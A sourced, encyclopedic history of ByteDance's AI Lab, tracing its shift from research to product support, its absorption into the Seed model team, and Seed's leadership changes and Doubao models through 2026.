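# How ByteDance's AI Lab was absorbed into ByteDance Research and the Seed team

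## What was the AI Lab, and what happened to it between 2020 and early 2023?

The AI Lab, set up in 2016, was the central artificial intelligence research laboratory of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. From 2020 the company moved the lab's people closer to its products. It later put several research groups under a Head of Research, and in 2023 it began moving groups to Seed, the new team that builds the models behind the chatbot Doubao. Seed absorbed the whole lab in April 2025, according to TAIBO's *ByteDance robot research No.1 Kong Tao leaves his job* (2025). Most public information about these moves comes from press reports citing unnamed employees, so dates and titles often differ between accounts.

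Zhang Yiming, a former Microsoft engineer, founded ByteDance in 2012. Its first big product was Toutiao, a news app that chooses stories for each reader based on what they have viewed before. Douyin and TikTok choose short videos in much the same way, and Barrett (2020), in *A.I. in China*, attributed much of TikTok's hold on its users to the recommendation algorithms. This software works better the more it can determine about an article or video without human review, so ByteDance had a commercial reason to fund research on language and images.

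The lab's fields included natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), machine learning, computer vision and augmented reality, according to its website, as cited in Ding's *ByteDance AI Lab Head to Leave as TikTok Faces Global Headwinds* (2020). Ma Wei-Ying joined in February 2017 as a vice president and head of the lab, after nearly 16 years at Microsoft Research Asia. He reported directly to Zhang Yiming, according to TAIBO's *Li Hang, the head of ByteAI Lab, has officially stepped down* (2025). The usual figures for the lab's growth, from five researchers in 2016 to 150 by the end of 2018, are from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, as cited in Song's *ByteDance’s top AI scientist resigns amid TikTok’s global setbacks*. The Org's profile of Ma, *Wei-Ying*, says more than 300 researchers were recruited, but that would be a count of hires over three and a half years,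 and the same profile credits Ma with founding a lab that existed before he came.

Ma described some of the early work to TechNode (2017). In one project, a program learned to write fake news from the company's collection of real hoaxes. A second program trained on its output and on genuine articles to tell the two apart, and the two programs improved each other. The lab did something similar with translation. One program translated a Chinese story into English and another translated it back into Chinese, which helped to improve both. Ma seems to have brought this idea with him, since his official biography, Tsinghua AIR's *马维英*, lists a 2016 paper on "dual learning" for machine translation. Other software offered Toutiao's writers four headlines for an article and tested which one did best with readers, or tried to predict which stories would spread.

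### From laboratory to platform

A research laboratory in the full sense picks its own questions. Its staff may spend years on a problem that no product needs yet, and their managers judge them on new methods and published papers. A technical platform takes requests from product teams, such as a better speech recogniser for one app or a filter for another. Its engineers build each component once, supply it to all the teams, and are judged on whether it works in the product. People with the same training can do either job. The difference is who sets the agenda, and the person the unit's head reports to is a good clue to that.

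The AI Lab always had to serve ByteDance's products as well as do research. IT World Canada described Ma in a speaker's biography as the leader of researchers doing "fundamental research", but the lab wrote on its own website, in a line Song quoted, "We are directly responsible for critical products and services". Ma's Tsinghua biography credits him with technology used in Douyin, TikTok, Toutiao, a video editor and the workplace software Feishu. So whatever happened in 2020 shifted the balance between research and service in a lab that was already doing plenty of service.

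The most definite account of that shift is *Li Hang, head of ByteDance AI Lab, resigns*, a 2025 article from the Chinese news site AI在线. The article says that in 2020 the lab changed from a "group-level forward-looking project", meaning a future-oriented project run for the whole company, into a technical platform supporting several business teams. It also says that Ma, who had reported to Zhang Yiming, began reporting to Zhang Nan, the head of Douyin, at the same time. The article appeared five years after the event and cited "self-media", meaning independent accounts on social media.

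The timing is at least plausible. On 12 March 2020, ByteDance (2020) announced that Zhang Nan (Kelly Zhang) would become chief executive of ByteDance China and take charge of Toutiao, Douyin and the company's other products for the Chinese market. A few days later, *ByteDance and the Rise of Three Zhangs* (Tuna, 2020) reported that Zhang Yiming was turning to the business abroad. A lab that worked largely for Chinese apps could well have moved with them to Zhang Nan's organisation, but this is an inference, and Tuna did not mention the lab.

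EqualOcean reported in July 2020 that the lab instead belonged to the Data department, which handled recommendation, search, advertising and system architecture for all of ByteDance's products. It said the lab's teams would deal with the Data department directly after Ma left. Some insiders guessed that the lab's position in the company had "further declined", which suggests they thought it had already been slipping.

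These two accounts are hard to reconcile. They may describe different months, or Ma may have reported to one executive while his teams sat in another's department, but neither outlet gave enough dates to tell. EqualOcean's account has the advantage of being written at the time, but it fits a little awkwardly with the lab later getting a new head. In both accounts, the lab moved closer to the people who ran the products and the data systems.

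### Ma leaves and Li Hang takes over

ByteDance confirmed on 28 July 2020 that Ma was leaving. A spokeswoman thanked him for his "important contribution", and it was unclear who would replace him, according to Reuters' *ByteDance AI lab head quits as TikTok faces increased scrutiny* (2020). The company did not give Ding a reason, but according to Song it told 36Kr that Ma had decided out of personal interest to teach at Tsinghua University and would stay on as a technical consultant. He was going to a research institute that Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, was setting up at Tsinghua.

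Much of the press reported Ma's departure alongside TikTok's troubles. India had banned the app at the end of June, and the United States was considering a ban. Song and Ding both mentioned the two countries' actions, and Reuters mentioned the possible American ban, but none of them offered evidence that these troubles led to Ma's exit. EqualOcean cited an insider who had told the Chinese press that the departure might be related to TikTok's difficulties in North America and to "AI engineering problems".

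The second phrase may be more useful. In 2021, after more of the lab's scientists had left, an industry insider cited in Pandaily's *Wang Changhu, Head of Vision Technology and Former Director of AI Lab* complained that ByteDance had overestimated the value of AI and underestimated how hard it was to put into use, and so paid its experts more than their work was worth. If ByteDance had come to agree, it would have had an obvious motive to place its researchers under product managers. But both remarks are anonymous, and Ma's later career fits the official explanation well. He is still at the Tsinghua institute, where his group works on AI for biology, chemistry and materials.

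Li Hang succeeded Ma. He had joined ByteDance in 2017 from Huawei, where he directed the Noah's Ark Laboratory, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Hang Li*. When Ma resigned, the AI Lab's website listed Li first among nine directors, and EqualOcean reported speculation that he would get the job. According to TAIBO, he took over in mid-2020.

The lab had nine directors, which helps explain why English-language coverage was confused about who ran it. When Li Lei, a specialist in language processing, left for the University of California, Santa Barbara, in August 2021, The China Project's *TikTok brain drain as head of AI lab leaves ByteDance?* presented him as the head of the lab. He was one of its directors, and by TAIBO's account Li Hang had already been in charge for a year.

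Wang Changhu, another director, had already changed jobs within the company. He had joined the lab in 2017 as a computer vision scientist, spent three years as a director there, and became head of Vision Technology in January 2021. Pandaily described that team's work as understanding the content of posts and videos and judging their quality for Douyin and other short-video apps, games, services aimed at teenagers, and the advertising business. His move is the best-documented case of a senior researcher going from the lab to product support in these years, but Pandaily did not say whether any of the lab's other vision researchers went with him. Wang left ByteDance later in 2021.

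The Association for Computing Machinery published an interview with Li Hang on 24 January 2023 (ACM, 2023). The interviewer said that Li had previously served as Director of the AI Lab and had recently become Head of Research. Li said that his teams worked on language, robotics and the use of AI in science, among other fields. Another was responsible AI, which studies how to make models safe and trustworthy.

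His examples are odd ones for a unit that had supposedly turned into a platform, because neither has an obvious use in a news or video app. The robotics team had won a 2022 contest in which a simulated robot had to find a given object in surroundings it had never seen. The science team, with colleagues at Peking University, had used deep learning to solve Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for real solids.

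Li also described two pieces of product work. One was for Toutiao's search engine. A search engine can use clicks to learn which results are relevant, but people also click whatever is at the top of the page. An algorithm that treats every click as a sign of relevance will therefore keep favouring results it has already ranked high. Li and his colleagues developed a method that corrects for this bias during training. The other was a desk lamp for primary school pupils, on sale from 2020, with a camera and a dialogue system. A child could point at an unknown word in a book and ask what it meant. Li's teams were thus still choosing some of their own research questions while spending the rest of their time on products.

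When Li gave examples of his teams, he did not mention speech, translation, or two fields on the lab's 2020 list, computer vision and augmented reality. His list was open-ended, so these omissions do not show that all four had moved elsewhere, though Wang's move might suggest it.

### ByteDance Research and Volcano Engine

In a common short version of this history, ByteDance dissolved the AI Lab name into ByteDance Research and Volcano Engine. The ByteDance Research half has some support, because Li's groups came to put that name on their papers and it fits his title of Head of Research, though neither he nor his interviewer used the name in January 2023.

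The half about Volcano Engine is much weaker. Volcano Engine is a business that sells ByteDance's technology to other companies. China Electronics News (2020) reported its launch on 30 June 2020, four weeks before Ma's departure became public, and described it as a platform that used big data and AI to provide corporate customers with products and solutions. It has since grown into what Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 31)* (2026) calls ByteDance's cloud computing arm. Since the lab made this kind of technology, some of its groups could plausibly have moved there. Machine translation and speech are the most likely candidates, because ByteDance used Volcano names for both.

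The record for translation starts in November 2020, when *The Volctrans Machine Translation System for WMT20* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2020) described the team's entry in an annual translation competition. Li Lei and Wang Mingxuan, who both worked on translation at the lab, co-wrote the paper. Wang's group was still using the VolcTrans name two years later, in *The VolcTrans System for WMT22 Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (Qian, Hu and colleagues). Yet a web page collecting ByteDance AI Lab's speech translation research presents papers by Wang and his colleagues from as late as 2022 under the lab's name. The researchers evidently still called themselves the AI Lab while working on a system with a Volcano label.

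Speech looks much the same. In an undated article, *How ByteDance’s AI Lab is Revolutionizing Intelligent Speech for Content Creation*, ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, promoted the company's speech synthesis and recognition to software developers. It introduced the featured expert, Yin Xiang, as a leader at the AI Lab. If the speech group had belonged to Volcano Engine by then, the company would have had good reason to say so. Speech research is now in Seed, and ByteDance Seed's *Speech* lists simultaneous interpreting among the team's projects. A transfer to Volcano Engine would therefore have required a second transfer to Seed.

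Some engineers may still have changed departments. The belief could have arisen because Volcano Engine was selling what the lab made. The names are also easy to confuse. Pandaily lists "Volcano" among the products that Wang Changhu's vision team served, but this refers to Huoshan, a short-video app whose name means volcano. His move had nothing to do with the cloud business.

The AI Lab's name was also still in use at least two years after the lab was supposedly dissolved. In February 2025 the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*, drawing on employees with access to ByteDance's internal reporting system, described Li as "head of research and director of the AI Lab". TAIBO still called him the lab's head that June, when it reported that he had stepped down. Reporters do keep using old titles, and ACM had described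 his directorship in the past tense in 2023. But the lab was reportedly absorbed into Seed in April 2025, which would mean it still existed until then. Li's appointment as Head of Research therefore probably changed his title and left the AI Lab in place, with fewer of its original people.

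## How was Seed created in 2023, and what did it take from the AI Lab?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few of the AI Lab's many language researchers worked on large language models, the kind of system behind the chatbot. These models learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and can then answer questions, translate or write code without separate training for each task. According to LatePost, a Chinese business outlet whose account Leiphone's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？* retold in December 2026, the lab's language group had about 100 people before 2023, and only about ten of them studied these models. Caijing, a business magazine, had given almost the same figures in an article that Wenxuecity (2023) reposted that April, citing one unnamed employee who may also have been LatePost's source. Most of the group improved translation software or worked on Xiao'an, an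 assistant in Douyin that helps protect users from fraud and online abuse.

Li Hang, the head of the lab, was interested in language models. He had published an essay on them in July 2022, and in January 2023 he told ACM that ChatGPT "again demonstrates the great potential of language modeling". But he thought the approach had evident limits. He hoped for a new version of the Transformer, the type of neural network these models use, with one part for grammar and another for vocabulary, as in the human brain. This was a long-term research idea that would not have given ByteDance a rival to ChatGPT within the year.

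Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive, later criticised the whole company for being slow. At a staff meeting on 30 January 2024, he complained that in ByteDance's half-yearly technical reviews "discussions related to GPT did not emerge until 2023", although OpenAI had released the first GPT model in 2018, according to TMTPost's *ByteDance Reported to Secretly Create AI Products including Digital Human* (2024). In the account given by Lim (2024), in *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave*, staff only started talking about ChatGPT in 2023, which would mean a delay of a few weeks, whereas Liang's comparison with 2018 implies about five years. Lv (2025), in *ByteDance's Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage*, reported that he repeated the point to staff in February 2025 and added that the leading AI start-ups had begun work between 2018 and 2021.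 The lab's ten or so specialists could easily have worked for years without their subject reaching a company-wide review, so their work does not contradict him.

### The founding, and three teams at once

ByteDance's own description of Seed (2025) gives only 2023 as the founding date. *ByteDance's AI Legacy and Strategy*, from the newsletter aiproem, puts the founding in "early 2023", and press reports from the time support this. TechNode's *ByteDance to emphasize search and imaging as it develops ChatGPT rival* (24 February 2023) reported, citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, that ByteDance had set up a large language model team. Zhu Wenjia, a TikTok executive, was to oversee both this team and another for image models.

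Zhu's appointment was reported more than two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. This counts against another account of the founding, in which ByteDance formed a task force under Li Hang after GPT-4's release and put Zhu in charge only later.

Li did have a part in the work, though. Caijing's article described an effort spread over several departments and three countries. Zhu was the "first person in charge" and his team was in Singapore. Xiang Liang, who ran the applied machine learning department, had people in Seattle and had recently started his own model project. In Beijing, the AI Lab's language group, under Chen Jiaze, had made large language models its main work since January. It was considering building on BLOOM, a free multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. A reporter who talked to people at the lab could easily have heard a different founding story from one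 who talked to Zhu's staff. TechNode and Caijing wrote only of a "large model" team in those months, so the name Seed may have come later.

The arrival of Yang Hongxia, an AI specialist from the e-commerce company Alibaba, added to the confusion. *ByteDance hires former Alibaba AI expert to build large AI model* (Dong, 2023) repeated a 36Kr report that she would lead the AI Lab and report to Yang Zhenyuan, a vice president. A few weeks later, Caijing reported that she was in Xiang's team and that Li was the lab's director. Caijing was probably right, because Li kept that job until 2025.

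By April 2023 ByteDance had given Zhu's team the use of several thousand A100s, the Nvidia chips then standard for training large models, which had a market price of about 100,000 yuan each. According to Wenxuecity's repost, it had also given the team a batch of A100s originally planned for the commercial team. Even so, management had not fully committed to building its own models. A person close to ByteDance told the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the company had at first wanted to invest in two start-ups, MiniMax and Jieyue Xingchen (StepFun), and dropped the plan only in June 2023, as TMTPost reported. In July ByteDance reportedly moved Lu You, the head of Douyin's social business, into the model team under Zhu (TechNode, *ByteDance's LLM team appoints new head from Douyin*, 2023).

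### Why Zhu Wenjia?

Zhu had worked in search and recommendation. He was a senior architect in the search department of Baidu, China's largest search company, before he joined ByteDance in 2015. He became chief executive of Toutiao in 2019 and moved to TikTok in February 2021 to run its product engineering. ByteDance's search department also reported to him.

Zhu had been at ByteDance for almost ten years by 2025, when Wu Yonghui joined Seed from Google DeepMind. Lv describes both careers in *China's TikTok Owner Taps Google AI Expert Wu Yonghui*. Some automatically generated profiles confuse the two and call Zhu a former DeepMind researcher.

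ByteDance gave this research problem to Zhu even though it had a laboratory full of scientists. An employee quoted by Caijing explained the difference between the three leaders by placing them on a line from academic research to practical use. Li was at the academic end, Xiang was in the middle, and Zhu, with "comprehensive engineering and technical management experience", was at the practical end.

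Much of the work of training a language model resembles building a search engine. For pretraining, the first and broadest stage, engineers have to gather a vast amount of text from web pages, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind of material to keep. Search engineers already do most of this, because an index full of spam gives bad results. They also know how to keep one job running across thousands of machines and how to test whether a small change has improved the output. ByteDance made the connection in a 2024 profile of the man who led its language-model pretraining. He had previously built the company's search system "from scratch", and in his new job he worked on cleaning and blending data, among other things.

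In early 2023 ByteDance planned to use the model mainly to improve search in Douyin and TikTok, so the head of search would have been among its first users. The basic method was also no longer a secret. Caijing compared OpenAI to the first ship to reach a new continent, with everyone else following a fairly certain course. An engineer who could organise a large team quickly was a sensible choice for following that course, though perhaps less so for finding new methods first.

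### What moved from the lab

Seed first took the language group from the AI Lab. TAIBO dates the transfers "starting from 2023" without giving a month, but Caijing still placed the group in the lab that April, so it probably moved no earlier than the spring. It is also unclear whether all of its roughly 100 people moved. TAIBO describes the unit as the language group "responsible for large language models", which could mean the whole group after its change of direction in January or only its specialists in those models. If everyone moved, about nine in ten had been working on something else a few months before. Seed would then have gained many capable language engineers, but not a team with long experience of training large language models.

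The group developing PixelDance, a video-generation system, joined Seed later. According to Leiphone, it was still part of the AI Lab while a second ByteDance team, led by a researcher who arrived in 2024, tried a different technical approach.

Seed also got at least one former member of the lab who had spent years in product engineering before working on foundation models. ByteDance's *Top Seed Talent Program* describes the head of the Doubao Foundation team, evidently Xiang Liang, as a former AI Lab scientist who had worked on video understanding. He then took charge of the recommendation system, and joined applied machine learning in 2021.

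Robotics, AI for science and responsible AI stayed with Li. According to TAIBO, there was a reporting line to Zhu from 2024. The English text doesn't name who reported to him, but it most likely means Li, because the next paragraph says Li "turned to report" to Wu in 2025. If so, what remained of the lab came under Zhu, the head of Seed, about a year before Seed formally absorbed it.

### Seed builds the models, Flow builds the apps

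ByteDance split its AI work between two departments. Seed trains the models, and Flow builds products with them, such as the Doubao app. A model only takes in text or images and produces more of them, so a product team has to design the app, decide what it should remember about a user, and find out why people stop using it. What users ask and how they react can also help improve the next model. OpenAI had the same combination in GPT and ChatGPT, and Caijing noted that most big Chinese companies were copying it.

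Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, sells the models to other companies. In April 2023 it announced that it would not develop large models itself and would supply computing power to those who did, according to *ByteDance's Cloud Computing Unit Volcano Engine Says It Won't Develop Large AI Models* (Lv, 2023).

News of Flow came out on 27 November 2023, the same day ByteDance confirmed that it was giving up its games business. China Electronics News asked the company about the new department but had received no answer by press time. The Doubao app had already been public for three months, so Flow either took over an existing product or had been operating for some time before its name was reported. Zhu Jun, ByteDance's vice president of product and strategy and a former TikTok product manager, took charge of Flow's products. Some of TikTok's main product staff reportedly moved there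 too. By March 2024 Flow had three products: Doubao, a similar chatbot for users abroad called Cici, and Kouzi, a tool that lets people without programming skills make their own chatbots.

In early 2024 ByteDance reportedly made Seed and Flow first-level departments, the top layer of its organisation, and had them report to Liang. Lv also wrote in a February 2025 article that Zhu reported directly to Liang. The AI Lab had started in much the same position, with Ma Wei-Ying reporting to Zhang Yiming.

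### From Skylark to Doubao

Seed's first model was Skylark, or Yunque in Chinese. ByteDance never formally announced it, but the name became public in August 2023, when the model was in the first batch to pass review under China's new rules for generative AI services. On 17 August the company opened the Doubao app, which ran on Skylark, for public testing. In February, 36Kr's sources had predicted a model by the middle of the year, so Zhu's team was roughly on time.

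ByteDance may not have done all of this unaided. Lim cited a December 2023 report by The Verge that ByteDance had been using OpenAI's technology to train its own chatbot, against OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account.

On 15 May 2024 ByteDance relaunched the models under the Doubao name. There were nine, according to Lv's *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* (2024). They included Doubao Pro, the strongest, a cheaper Doubao Lite, and versions for recognising speech or playing characters. According to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance launches low-cost Doubao AI models* (2024), Doubao Pro could take in up to 128,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads) at once, and 1,000 tokens are about 750 English words.

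The price got most of the attention. Companies would pay as little as 0.0008 yuan for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, so one yuan bought 1.25 million tokens, or more than 900,000 English words of input. Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, said this was 99.3 per cent below the industry average. That figure is based on a price of 0.12 yuan, which Pandaily's *ByteDance Released DouBao Large Model* described as typical for models of the same specification. Lv's article mistakenly printed the new price in cents instead of yuan, making it a hundred times too low. Within a week Alibaba had cut its prices too, and Baidu was offering models at "rock-bottom prices", according to Lim's (2024) *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*.

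An outside evaluation, FlagEval, is better evidence of the quality of Seed's research than a low price, which shows what ByteDance was willing to spend. aiproem reported that one version of Doubao Pro scored 75.96 on FlagEval's objective questions, second only to GPT-4 among closed models, and that it also came second in the subjective part of the test.

Doubao grew quickly. At the May 2024 launch it had more than 26 million monthly users and had passed 100 million downloads, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Enters AI Arena with Doubao, Offering Ultra-Low Cost and Versatile Applications* (2024). According to Lv, it had more daily users than any other AI app in China in the last quarter of 2024. Firm totals for that quarter are harder to find. aiproem gives an undated figure of over 60 million monthly users, which would fit late 2024, and cites the data firm QuestMobile for 110 million in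 the first quarter of 2025. Flow deserves some of the credit, as does Douyin, which promoted Doubao to its own enormous audience.

### Hiring from outside

According to LatePost, as cited by Leiphone, Zhang Yiming, who stepped down as chief executive in 2021, met frequently with AI researchers from the last quarter of 2023, including some who had not yet finished their doctorates.

In May 2024 ByteDance started Top Seed, a programme for recent PhD graduates that also offers research internships to students. According to 心月 (2025), ByteDance wanted the top 5 per cent of people in the field and cared more about their enthusiasm for the technology than their past achievements. Leiphone puts the pay for some recruits at a million yuan a year or more. Qin Yujia, one of the first recruits, joined from Tsinghua University that July and worked on agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer.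 aiproem repeats a rumour that the programme has a couple of thousand members, but this is hard to believe, since Leiphone estimates all of Seed at about 1,000 people in late 2026.

ByteDance also recruited established researchers. Jiang Lu, who had worked on video generation at Google, and Zhou Chang, who had led work on Alibaba's Tongyi models, both joined in 2024. According to TechNode's *ByteDance recruits Alibaba's large model leader amid dispute* (2024), Zhou reportedly got an eight-figure annual pay package and a position two levels above his old one, and more than ten colleagues were to come with him. At Seed he first led research on world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change, and on models that interact through several media at once.

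## Why did ByteDance hire Wu Yonghui, and what did the new leadership change?

At the start of 2025 ByteDance's Doubao was the most used AI app in China, but an insider quoted in Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* called the language model behind it "merely average". That January DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a technical team of fewer than 200 people, released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 was strong and cheap, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek's website and app drew 100 million visits in a week, the South China Morning Post reported, and in late January the app passed Doubao in daily users.

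DeepSeek also helped ByteDance's older rivals. The internet company Tencent built DeepSeek's model into its products and quickly gained users, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*. So ByteDance could no longer count on Douyin's large audience to keep Doubao ahead.

In February Liang Rubo, the chief executive, told staff again that the company had been slow. He set three AI goals for the year, and the first was to explore the upper limits of intelligence. The other two were new kinds of interface and stronger network effects, which make a product more useful as more people join it, and none of the three was about Doubao's number of daily users.

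DeepSeek is probably only part of the reason ByteDance hired Wu. By one unconfirmed account he started on 17 February, about three weeks after DeepSeek passed Doubao, and companies seldom recruit a rival's vice president that fast. ByteDance may well have been talking to him before anyone there worried about R1. It had also wanted more basic research for some time. When rumours of a ByteDance institute for large models circulated in the second half of 2024, the company replied that it had a long-term plan to strengthen such research but had not decided on an independent institution.

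Wu joined Google after finishing his doctorate in 2008 and stayed for nearly 17 years. He first worked on search ranking and later on neural machine translation, which trains neural networks on examples of translated text. From 2014 he was in Google Brain, the company's deep learning research team, according to Lv. He became a vice president of research at Google DeepMind in September 2023 and was one of the main researchers in charge of Gemini, Google's family of large models. He was also a Google Fellow, a title for very senior technical staff.

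Wu's background covered both ends of the spectrum on which Caijing's source had placed ByteDance's AI leaders in 2023. He had worked on a search engine with an enormous number of users, as Zhu Wenjia had, and had a long record of published research, like Li Hang. He had also helped run a programme that trained some of the world's strongest models, which neither Zhu nor Li had done.

### Did Wu replace Zhu?

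The Chinese outlet GenAI, citing insiders, reported in February 2025 that Wu would replace Zhu as head of Seed. But ByteDance told Pandaily that both would stay in Seed and report to Liang, with Wu concentrating on basic research and Zhu on applications of the models. According to TechNode, Jiemian still called Zhu the leader of Seed and compared Wu's position to a chief scientist's. LatePost described the two as co-leaders.

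ByteDance employees with access to the internal system told the South China Morning Post that three team leaders who had reported to Zhu now reported to Wu. They were Li Hang, who brought what remained of the AI Lab; Xiang Liang, who had led the development of Doubao's language model; and Huang Wenhao, a co-founder of the start-up 01.AI who had joined Seed in 2024. According to LatePost, Wu's part of Seed covered language, vision, speech and world models. Wu reported directly to Liang Rubo, which The Information noted put him on the same level as TikTok's chief executive.

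ByteDance's statement was accurate about the formal arrangement, but GenAI's insiders were closer to the truth about who now ran model development. Within eight months, the formal arrangement changed as well. Zhu stopped reporting to Liang and began reporting to Wu in October 2025, according to 钛媒体's *字节Seed大重组*, and Leiphone gives the same month. From then on, Wu was in charge of all of Seed, including Zhu's applications work.

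### The last of the AI Lab

By this time the lab consisted mainly of the groups for robotics, AI for science and responsible AI. Leiphone reports that these groups joined Seed one after another around the time Wu arrived, but gives no month. TAIBO's report on Kong Tao gives a more exact date, April 2025, which fits the other evidence. Li was still listed as the lab's director in February, so it seems that he moved under Wu first and the lab formally merged into Seed about two months later.

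On 16 June 2025 TAIBO reported, citing informed sources, that Li had stepped down as head of the lab and that his status in the company's system had changed to "labor/consultant". TAIBO mostly republishes other people's reports, and this one came from a social media account. Around the same time, there were reports of other changes in Seed's leadership, including an unconfirmed one that the head of visual generation had resigned.

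*Hang Li's homepage* seems hard to reconcile with a complete departure in June, because it lists papers from 2026 and still described him as the leader of Seed's teams in those three fields. He may have updated the list and forgotten the introduction. But the odd phrase "labor/consultant" suggests another explanation. In China, people past retirement age usually work under a service contract instead of an ordinary employment contract. Li, who received his first degree in 1988, would have been about 60 in 2025. He could have changed contracts and given up the directorship of a lab that no longer existed, while still leading its former teams.

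That is a guess, though it fits Li's profile at Tsinghua AIR. According to the profile, he led the "Seed Robotics, Seed AI for Science, and Seed Responsible AI teams", so he evidently ran them for at least some time under the Seed name. The profile lists all his ByteDance jobs as past and him as the institute's chief scientist, so he had left by the summer of 2026 for the same institute that Ma Wei-Ying joined in 2020.

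### Seed Edge and the three layers

While the old laboratory was being absorbed, ByteDance was setting up something similar inside Seed. On 23 January 2025, Lv reported in *ByteDance Sets Up AGI Research Team, Report Says* that a new project called Seed Edge would study long-term and uncertain questions on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human). The report came almost four weeks before Wu's reported first day, so he can't have come up with the project as an employee.

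Seed Edge began as a virtual team, whose members worked together on the project without forming a separate department. Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Seed Edge, Doubling Down on AGI Research* reported that ByteDance had long considered a research organisation, but consulted staff for only a week once it had a workable plan. The first topics included the limits of reasoning and perception, the joint design of models and hardware, and new ways for models to learn.

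Its working conditions differ from those of a product team. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Edge* offers researchers "extended evaluation cycles with no OKRs or semi-annual reviews", and computing resources set aside for each project. OKRs (objectives and key results) are goals that many technology companies use to track employees' progress. Researchers who have to show results every six months will tend to choose problems they can solve in that time. The three-year cycle sometimes cited does not appear in ByteDance's description or in either of these reports of the launch.

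When Wu arrived, he talked individually with more than 100 of Seed's core researchers, according to LatePost, as cited by Leiphone. He found many excellent people in groups that did not work together well. This was partly because ByteDance liked to let several teams try different approaches to the same problem and decide later which to support, as it had with its two video-generation teams. This method is useful when nobody knows which approach will work, but it is less suited to training one very large model, because different teams supply the data, algorithms and computing systems, and a fault in any of them can hold up the rest.

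During 2025 Seed divided its research into three layers. Edge was for long-term exploration, Focus for developing the next generation of models, and Base for training and delivering the current one. This shielded long-term researchers from product deadlines and made it clear who was responsible for meeting them. Wu also had teams share data and code within Seed. Some groups that had met quarterly began to report monthly, and some core teams talked roughly every two weeks.

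### Three months of trouble with Doubao 2.0

The new arrangements soon faced a hard test in training a large model, which is one long computation on thousands of chips. At each step the software compares the model's predictions with real data and slightly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Sometimes the errors suddenly grow, and engineers have to return to a saved copy and change something. A design that trains smoothly at a small size may become unstable at a larger one, and it can be difficult to tell whether the cause is the design, the data or the machines.

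In the second half of 2025, Seed's training of the next Doubao model became unstable as the model got bigger, and at one point could hardly continue. Several teams spent about three months changing the model's architecture and training data, according to LatePost's account in Leiphone.

ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 on 14 February 2026, just before the Spring Festival holiday. 环球网's *字节跳动发布豆包大模型2.0,主打真实世界复杂任务执行力* reported that the model achieved gold-medal results on International Mathematical Olympiad problems and outscored Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a benchmark of university-level competition mathematics. On tests of scientific knowledge, it was about level with Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Seed now had a language model that could compete with the best public models of the time, a year after DeepSeek had embarrassed ByteDance.

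The rescue needed the kind of cooperation that Wu had found lacking, and shared code and data presumably made it easier. But Gu Quanquan, a researcher who left in June 2026, told LatePost that the team took months to adopt some technical solutions, returning to the original proposals after long discussion and testing.

More frequent meetings help good ideas reach the right people, but someone still has to decide to use them. Gu's complaint has the benefit of hindsight. A wrong choice in a training run of this size can waste weeks of expensive computing, so some of the testing was probably sensible. Nobody can know how long the old Seed would have taken over the same problem. At most, the reorganisation can be credited with getting the model out in time, and it does not seem to have made decisions quick.

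### Who left

More than 70 people left Seed in about a year, and 30 of them took jobs in AI infrastructure at Tencent, according to an April 2026 item in DoNews' *字节Seed*. In a team of about 1,000, this would be a loss of roughly 7 per cent, which is not high for a technology company whose competitors were all hiring.

The seniority of some of those who left matters more. By November 2025, seven core researchers had left that year, including Jiang Lu, the video specialist from Google, who went to Apple after about a year at ByteDance. Others joined Meta. Xiang Liang and Zhou Chang temporarily took over some of the work.

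Huang Wenhao, one of the three leaders who had moved to Wu in February 2025, left in the autumn of 2026. At 01.AI he had led the training of the large model Yi-34B, but at Seed his work had gradually narrowed to testing models. The 钛媒体 columnist suggests that this job was too small for him and that Seed's increasingly fine division of labour is pushing out people who can do many things. This is plausible, but the columnist did not quote Huang.

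### The departments of August 2026

In late July 2026, Zhang Yiming told Seed's staff that ByteDance would "resolutely not distil", according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动成立AI数据与安全一级部门，王赢磊任负责人* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is a cheap way to copy some of its abilities. On 5 August, Liang said that ByteDance would develop its language models itself and accept being behind for a while. Without distillation, a company needs more good data of its own and better ways to train on it.

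The reorganisation that followed fits this policy. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) reported four new first-level departments, meaning the top level of Seed's foundation-model team, not of ByteDance as a whole. The department heads and their tasks below come from 钛媒体 and Leiphone.

| Department | Head | Task |
|---|---|---|
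| Pretrain Data | Li Chenggang | Prepares the data for the first stage of training; brings together teams that had worked separately on text, code, vision and speech |
| Horizon RL | Tang Shengyu | Uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and gets rewards for good ones, to raise its general ability |
| Product Posttrain-Work | Qin Yujia | Adapts models for office work, programming and other tasks that they carry out as agents |
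| Product Posttrain-Chat | Zhu Wenjia | Adapts models for conversation in consumer products such as Doubao |

Seed had thus grouped similar work together, even where the models were for different media. Zhu, who had led all of Seed in 2023, now ran one of its departments, his old applications team under a new name, alongside Qin, who had joined as a new graduate only two years earlier. In October, Seed added a fifth department, for alignment, 吕 (2026) reported in *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门*. Its head also reports to Wu.

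Part of Zhou Chang's work on models that combine images and language was moved to the teams for the basic language model. Conflicting reports later emerged that he was leaving to found a company, and Leiphone could not say whether the reorganisation had anything to do with his reported departure.

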